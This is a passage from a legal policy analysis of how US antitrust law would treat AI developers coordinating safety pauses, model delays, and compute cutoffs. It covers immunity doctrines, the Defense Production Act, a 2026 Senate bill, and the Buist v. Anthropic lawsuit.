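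Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a voluntary body's pause more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A looser promise is safer under antitrust law but easier to break. In October 2026, former FTC chair Lina Khan dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

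Members could argue that a halt to training is different because they would keep selling their existing models. The Justice Department rejected a similar distinction in 1969, when it sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year, so the case is evidence of the department's view but not a precedent on the merits. But an agreement to slow research can deprive customers of a better product, just as an agreement not to sell one can.

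Felstead thought a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause because the harm it would be meant to prevent could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. That is possible, but under *Professional Engineers* a trial judge has little freedom to weigh saved lives against lost competition. The members would have to persuade the judge that the pause was not a per se violation, and then justify it under the rule of reason by identifying a benefit to competition.

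### Why an executive order adds little

A president cannot repeal part of the Sherman Act by executive order. Implied immunity depends on what Congress intended when it gave an agency power over the conduct, such as the SEC's power over commissions at issue in *Gordon*. An executive order could recognize an AI body and assign an official to watch it, but that power would have to come from an existing statute.

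Encouragement from officials does not confer antitrust immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies defended a joint program to raise gasoline prices partly by arguing that the government had known about it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by federal employees gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it and these companies had not followed that procedure. *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* supports the same result when the encouragement comes from a regulator that has no power to lift the antitrust laws.

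An executive order could direct the Justice Department not to sue, but customers and excluded competitors could still seek treble damages, and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

The result changes if the government has legal authority to command the conduct. If a valid federal order required each developer to stop training, the developers would not be conspiring by complying. That authority must come from a statute, and a general order about AI safety could not supply it. An order could also start the process for a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, described below.

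### A federal statute and the developer who never joined

A federal statute would give the body a much stronger antitrust defense when it delays a member's model. Suppose that the agency has approved the testing rule, can overturn the body's decision and regularly uses that power. An antitrust court that condemned the delay might contradict the agency's ruling that the tests were necessary. All four *Credit Suisse* considerations would then favor immunity, at least if other courts follow the Seventh Circuit in applying the test outside securities law.

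The agency would have to conduct a substantive review, including evaluating the body's technical evidence. Otherwise, a plaintiff could compare the agency to the CFTC in the Seventh Circuit's 1992 decision denying the Board of Trade antitrust immunity.

The cutoff is the hardest case in the table because it closely resembles *Silver*. If the nonmember cannot appeal to the agency, *Silver* should control, and the lack of a hearing would defeat the body's defense.

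If the nonmember can appeal to the agency, the body could argue that the court should let the agency correct the mistake, as a court might if FINRA excluded a firm without a hearing. But regaining computing power without treble damages may do little for a start-up that has already run out of money.

The developer would have two good replies. First, the statute presumably required fair procedure, so the agency never authorized a cutoff without it. Second, the order also went to cloud providers that were not members, and the body may have had no authority to direct them. *NASD* protects an SRO's interpretation of its own rules, but an order to nonmembers is harder to describe as an interpretation. The developer would also have a constitutional objection like Alpine's if the cutoff could destroy its business before the government considered the merits.

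An emergency procedure could avoid most of these problems. The body could send its evidence to the agency, and the agency could order a short cutoff itself and hold a prompt hearing. The cloud providers would then be obeying the government rather than joining a boycott.

Whether the halt to training would be immune from antitrust law depends largely on what Congress has authorized. If the statute lets the agency approve industry-wide pauses, and the agency approves this one after considering its effects, the case resembles *Gordon*. If the statute covers only tests and audits, the members would be closer to Blue Cross in *National Gerimedical*, which acted without a regulator's authority. Hassabis's proposal to let a standards body coordinate a slowdown would therefore need statutory language about slowdowns, not just a general duty to promote safety.

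Felstead would prefer that Congress directly require each developer to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Congress would then have to choose the threshold or tell an agency how to choose it, which is the technical work that supporters of an SRO want the industry to do.

### Silence, a savings clause or an exemption

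The third row of the table would change if Congress addressed antitrust law in the statute. If the statute is silent, courts have to decide whether the agency's powers, and how it uses them, imply immunity. That favors the body in routine cases but leaves the cutoff uncertain. Members might not learn whether a halt was lawful until after they had carried it out.

A savings clause that named the antitrust laws would probably remove implied immunity, as the clause in Dodd-Frank did for swaps. The body would then have to defend delaying a model under the rule of reason. A judge might, however, refuse to treat compliance with an agency-approved test as evidence of collusion, as Judge Engelmayer proposed to do for the banks' use of permitted trading methods. The nonmember would have a good claim for treble damages. Members who joined a halt could face a per se claim even if the agency had approved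 the halt, unless the agency had ordered them to stop.

A clause that only preserved other remedies would have a less predictable effect, since similar clauses in the securities statutes did not prevent immunity in *Credit Suisse*.

An express exemption would protect whatever its terms covered, so vague terms would lead to disputes over what they meant. An exemption for "safety coordination," the phrase Thomas used in July, might protect the cutoff as well as the delayed model. Congress could instead exempt decisions that the body makes under an agency-approved rule, after a hearing, and subject to appeal, and add a savings clause that keeps antitrust law in force for everything else. This would protect the body's ordinary work but not private side deals.

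### State charters and the teeth whiteners

A state can also displace federal antitrust law, under a separate doctrine called state-action immunity. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has interpreted the Sherman Act as not covering restraints that a state imposes as a sovereign. Private parties can share this immunity if they act under a clearly expressed state policy to displace competition and the state actively supervises them.

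The leading case on supervision is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental licensing board were practicing dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors who whitened teeth in malls and salons, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many did. No state official outside the board reviewed the letters. The FTC charged the board with violating antitrust law, and the board replied that it was a state agency.

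The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, six to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates needs active state supervision to claim immunity, whatever the state calls the board. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision and not only the procedure, must have power to veto or change it, and must not compete in the market. The "mere potential" for supervision is not enough. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should have stopped once it found that the board was part of the state government.

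This standard is stricter than the one for federal agencies in *NASD*, where the SEC's silence helped the mutual funds. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), title insurers filed joint rates that took effect unless a state objected. The Supreme Court held that this was not active supervision where state officials had not really examined the rates.

When a state-chartered AI body delayed a model, an official would therefore need to review the evidence and have the power to reverse the decision. The cutoff in the example would fail because no official had considered it. A halt would need a clear basis in state law, and an official would have to approve its length and scope. Even then, a state that tried to stop training across the country would face constitutional questions about its power over commerce outside its borders.

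California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, shows how easily a charter could fall short. The bill, which stalled in the state Senate that year, would have let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. The attorney general would mainly have judged an organization's overall plan and whether to keep recognizing it, rather than reviewing its decisions on particular models.

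Its certifiers would have been private, so they would have needed active supervision for antitrust immunity even if no AI company controlled them. The protection for developers would not have applied to antitrust suits, because it concerned lawsuits over injuries. But organizations that only certified models might rarely have needed immunity, since offering a certificate is not a boycott.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

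Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president protect cooperation among competitors without a new statute. Thomas proposed using it until Congress could create an SRO. The section applies when conditions may threaten the national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

The president or a delegated official first consults industry, and the government runs the meetings at which companies develop an agreement. The official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that the companies could not achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or with no agreement at all. An agreement can last up to five years before it needs renewal. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process to let companies coordinate the supply of medical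 equipment during the pandemic.

Companies that follow the agreement gain a defense to federal and state antitrust suits. The defense covers only actions within the agreement's scope, and a company must prove that it complied with the rules. A plaintiff can defeat the defense by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

In the worked example, an agreement could protect extra tests for a member's model, and perhaps a six-month halt, if it described them specifically. Cutting off another company's computing power would be a poor candidate for protection, because the attorney general would have to explain why the purpose required competitors to do this when the government might act against the company directly.

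Section 708 protects companies that agree to cooperate but does not require any company to join, so a developer that wanted to keep training could stay out. This weakness makes it better suited to a temporary arrangement than to a permanent regulator.

### The bill from Schiff and Banks

Congress could provide broader protection by passing the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23. Schnabel and Crane's institute had developed its own proposal the year before and advised the sponsors. Representative Bob Latta, a sponsor of the House version, had sought a similar exemption through the House *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

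The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would let companies share information and assistance on these risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice identifying the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval.

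*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Schiff's office, describes the bill's protection as a "targeted affirmative defense." A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Under the bill, only an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. Even then, the attorney general could obtain an injunction by showing that the joint action violated antitrust law and would probably increase AI security risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a halt by American companies would let a less careful foreign lab take the lead.

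The bill's terms fit the six-month halt most easily. Members could send a notice, stop training and rely on the defense if someone sued. They would still have to convince a judge or jury that protecting their market position was at most an insubstantial motive. That could be difficult if the halt also kept a smaller rival from catching up.

A standing rule that delays any model until it passes a test fits less well, because the notice must describe a specific risk before the companies act, and members would adopt the rule before they knew what a future model could do. The body could reduce the doubt by sending another notice each time it withheld approval.

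The bill's protection for sharing information and assistance does not permit boycotts, price fixing or dividing markets. The bill does not apply the same limit to agreements that delay or restrict AI, and it does not say that companies may restrict only their own models. Members could therefore argue that an agreement to cut off a nonmember's computing power was an agreement to limit "development" or "training." The purpose test and the notice requirement would make that argument difficult, but neither would give the nonmember a hearing. Schnabel and Crane wrote in Just Security that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely." Congress could reduce the risk further by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements that delay or restrict AI, or by limiting those agreements to the participants' own systems.

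The bill also would not create an SRO. It would protect voluntary cooperation, but no agency would approve rules or hear appeals. A body would still need another statute to compel unwilling developers.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

The legal question became a public dispute on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated their discussions "or at least" enabled them. The government would not need to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

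Discussions about safety are easier to defend than an agreement to slow AI development, because competitors can compare test methods or report a dangerous flaw without agreeing to limit what they sell. A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would state only how those agencies intend to enforce the law. To protect the companies from private lawsuits, the government would have to use a statute such as section 708 of the Defense Production Act or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

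Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, responded on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said that the president would set AI policy. His suspicion has some basis, since a company can gain both from a rule that burdens smaller rivals and from permission to coordinate with larger ones.

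Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that in October the administration called the companies' efforts "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The article said the companies were seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. The administration's hostility also makes a section 708 agreement less likely, because the attorney general would have to approve it.

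Some senators were more receptive and tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly and that subscribers would get less for their money. They asked for treble damages and an injunction on behalf of paid subscribers across the country.

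The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not on internal documents or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explained that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. No judge had ruled on these claims when Stan wrote, two days after the filing.

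The plaintiffs' first difficulty will be proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, not just similar behavior by competitors. Public praise for a slowdown does not necessarily commit a company to slow down. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a model.

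The request for a waiver is weak evidence of guilt. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine normally protects petitioning the government for permission, and careful companies ask about legal risks before acting as well as after. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement that the companies carried out while they waited for an answer.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow development, the companies will be in a weak legal position. They have no supervising agency on which to base implied immunity. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan, and it does not need to, because good motives are no defense to a per se violation. The subscribers would still have to show how the agreement injured them, and they might find it hard to prove how much better their chatbots would have been without it.

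### Does existing law already allow enough safety work?

When asked about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could distinguish legitimate cooperation from collusion, and one suggested that a standard-setting organization could work within existing law. Another warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The most common position was that agencies should offer guidance and answer companies' questions promptly.

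The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts accept them. One respondent also identified a problem with relying on the rule of reason. *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from balancing lost competition against safety. If so, a court could find that a safety agreement is sincere and still condemn it under existing law.

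There is some evidence that AI companies can cooperate under existing law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has a system for sharing information. Altman's refusal to wait for an antitrust exemption suggests that at least one company thought useful work could begin without one.

Schnabel and Crane argue that uncertainty still prevents much of this work. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to warn a competitor quickly, but a company's lawyers cannot approve the call without a detailed review. Advice from the FTC or the Justice Department often takes months. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaborations in late 2024 and had not replaced them. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead argued that even a perceived risk of enforcement can deter a cautious company.

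Cybersecurity is a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies found that antitrust advice had made companies reluctant to share information about threats, and they issued a statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle. Congress added a statutory exemption the next year. Schnabel and Crane concede that the exemption may not have changed much of what was legal, but they say it made the law far clearer. They do not measure how much more information companies shared as a result.

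The evidence that antitrust law deters AI companies from cooperating comes largely from companies and people who favor an exemption. Meserole's testimony is the most useful because it identifies a specific discussion that did not happen. It cannot show how much distillation that discussion would have prevented. Schnabel and Crane also acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries help keep the labs from cooperating.

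There is less disagreement about sharing information than about stopping work. Clear guidelines could reassure lawyers about sharing test results, security flaws and signs of distillation, where existing law already gives companies a good defense. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the agencies to include safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity in their new guidelines. Guidelines could not give the same assurance for a six-month halt, because they would not bind the subscribers in *Buist* or any other private plaintiff.
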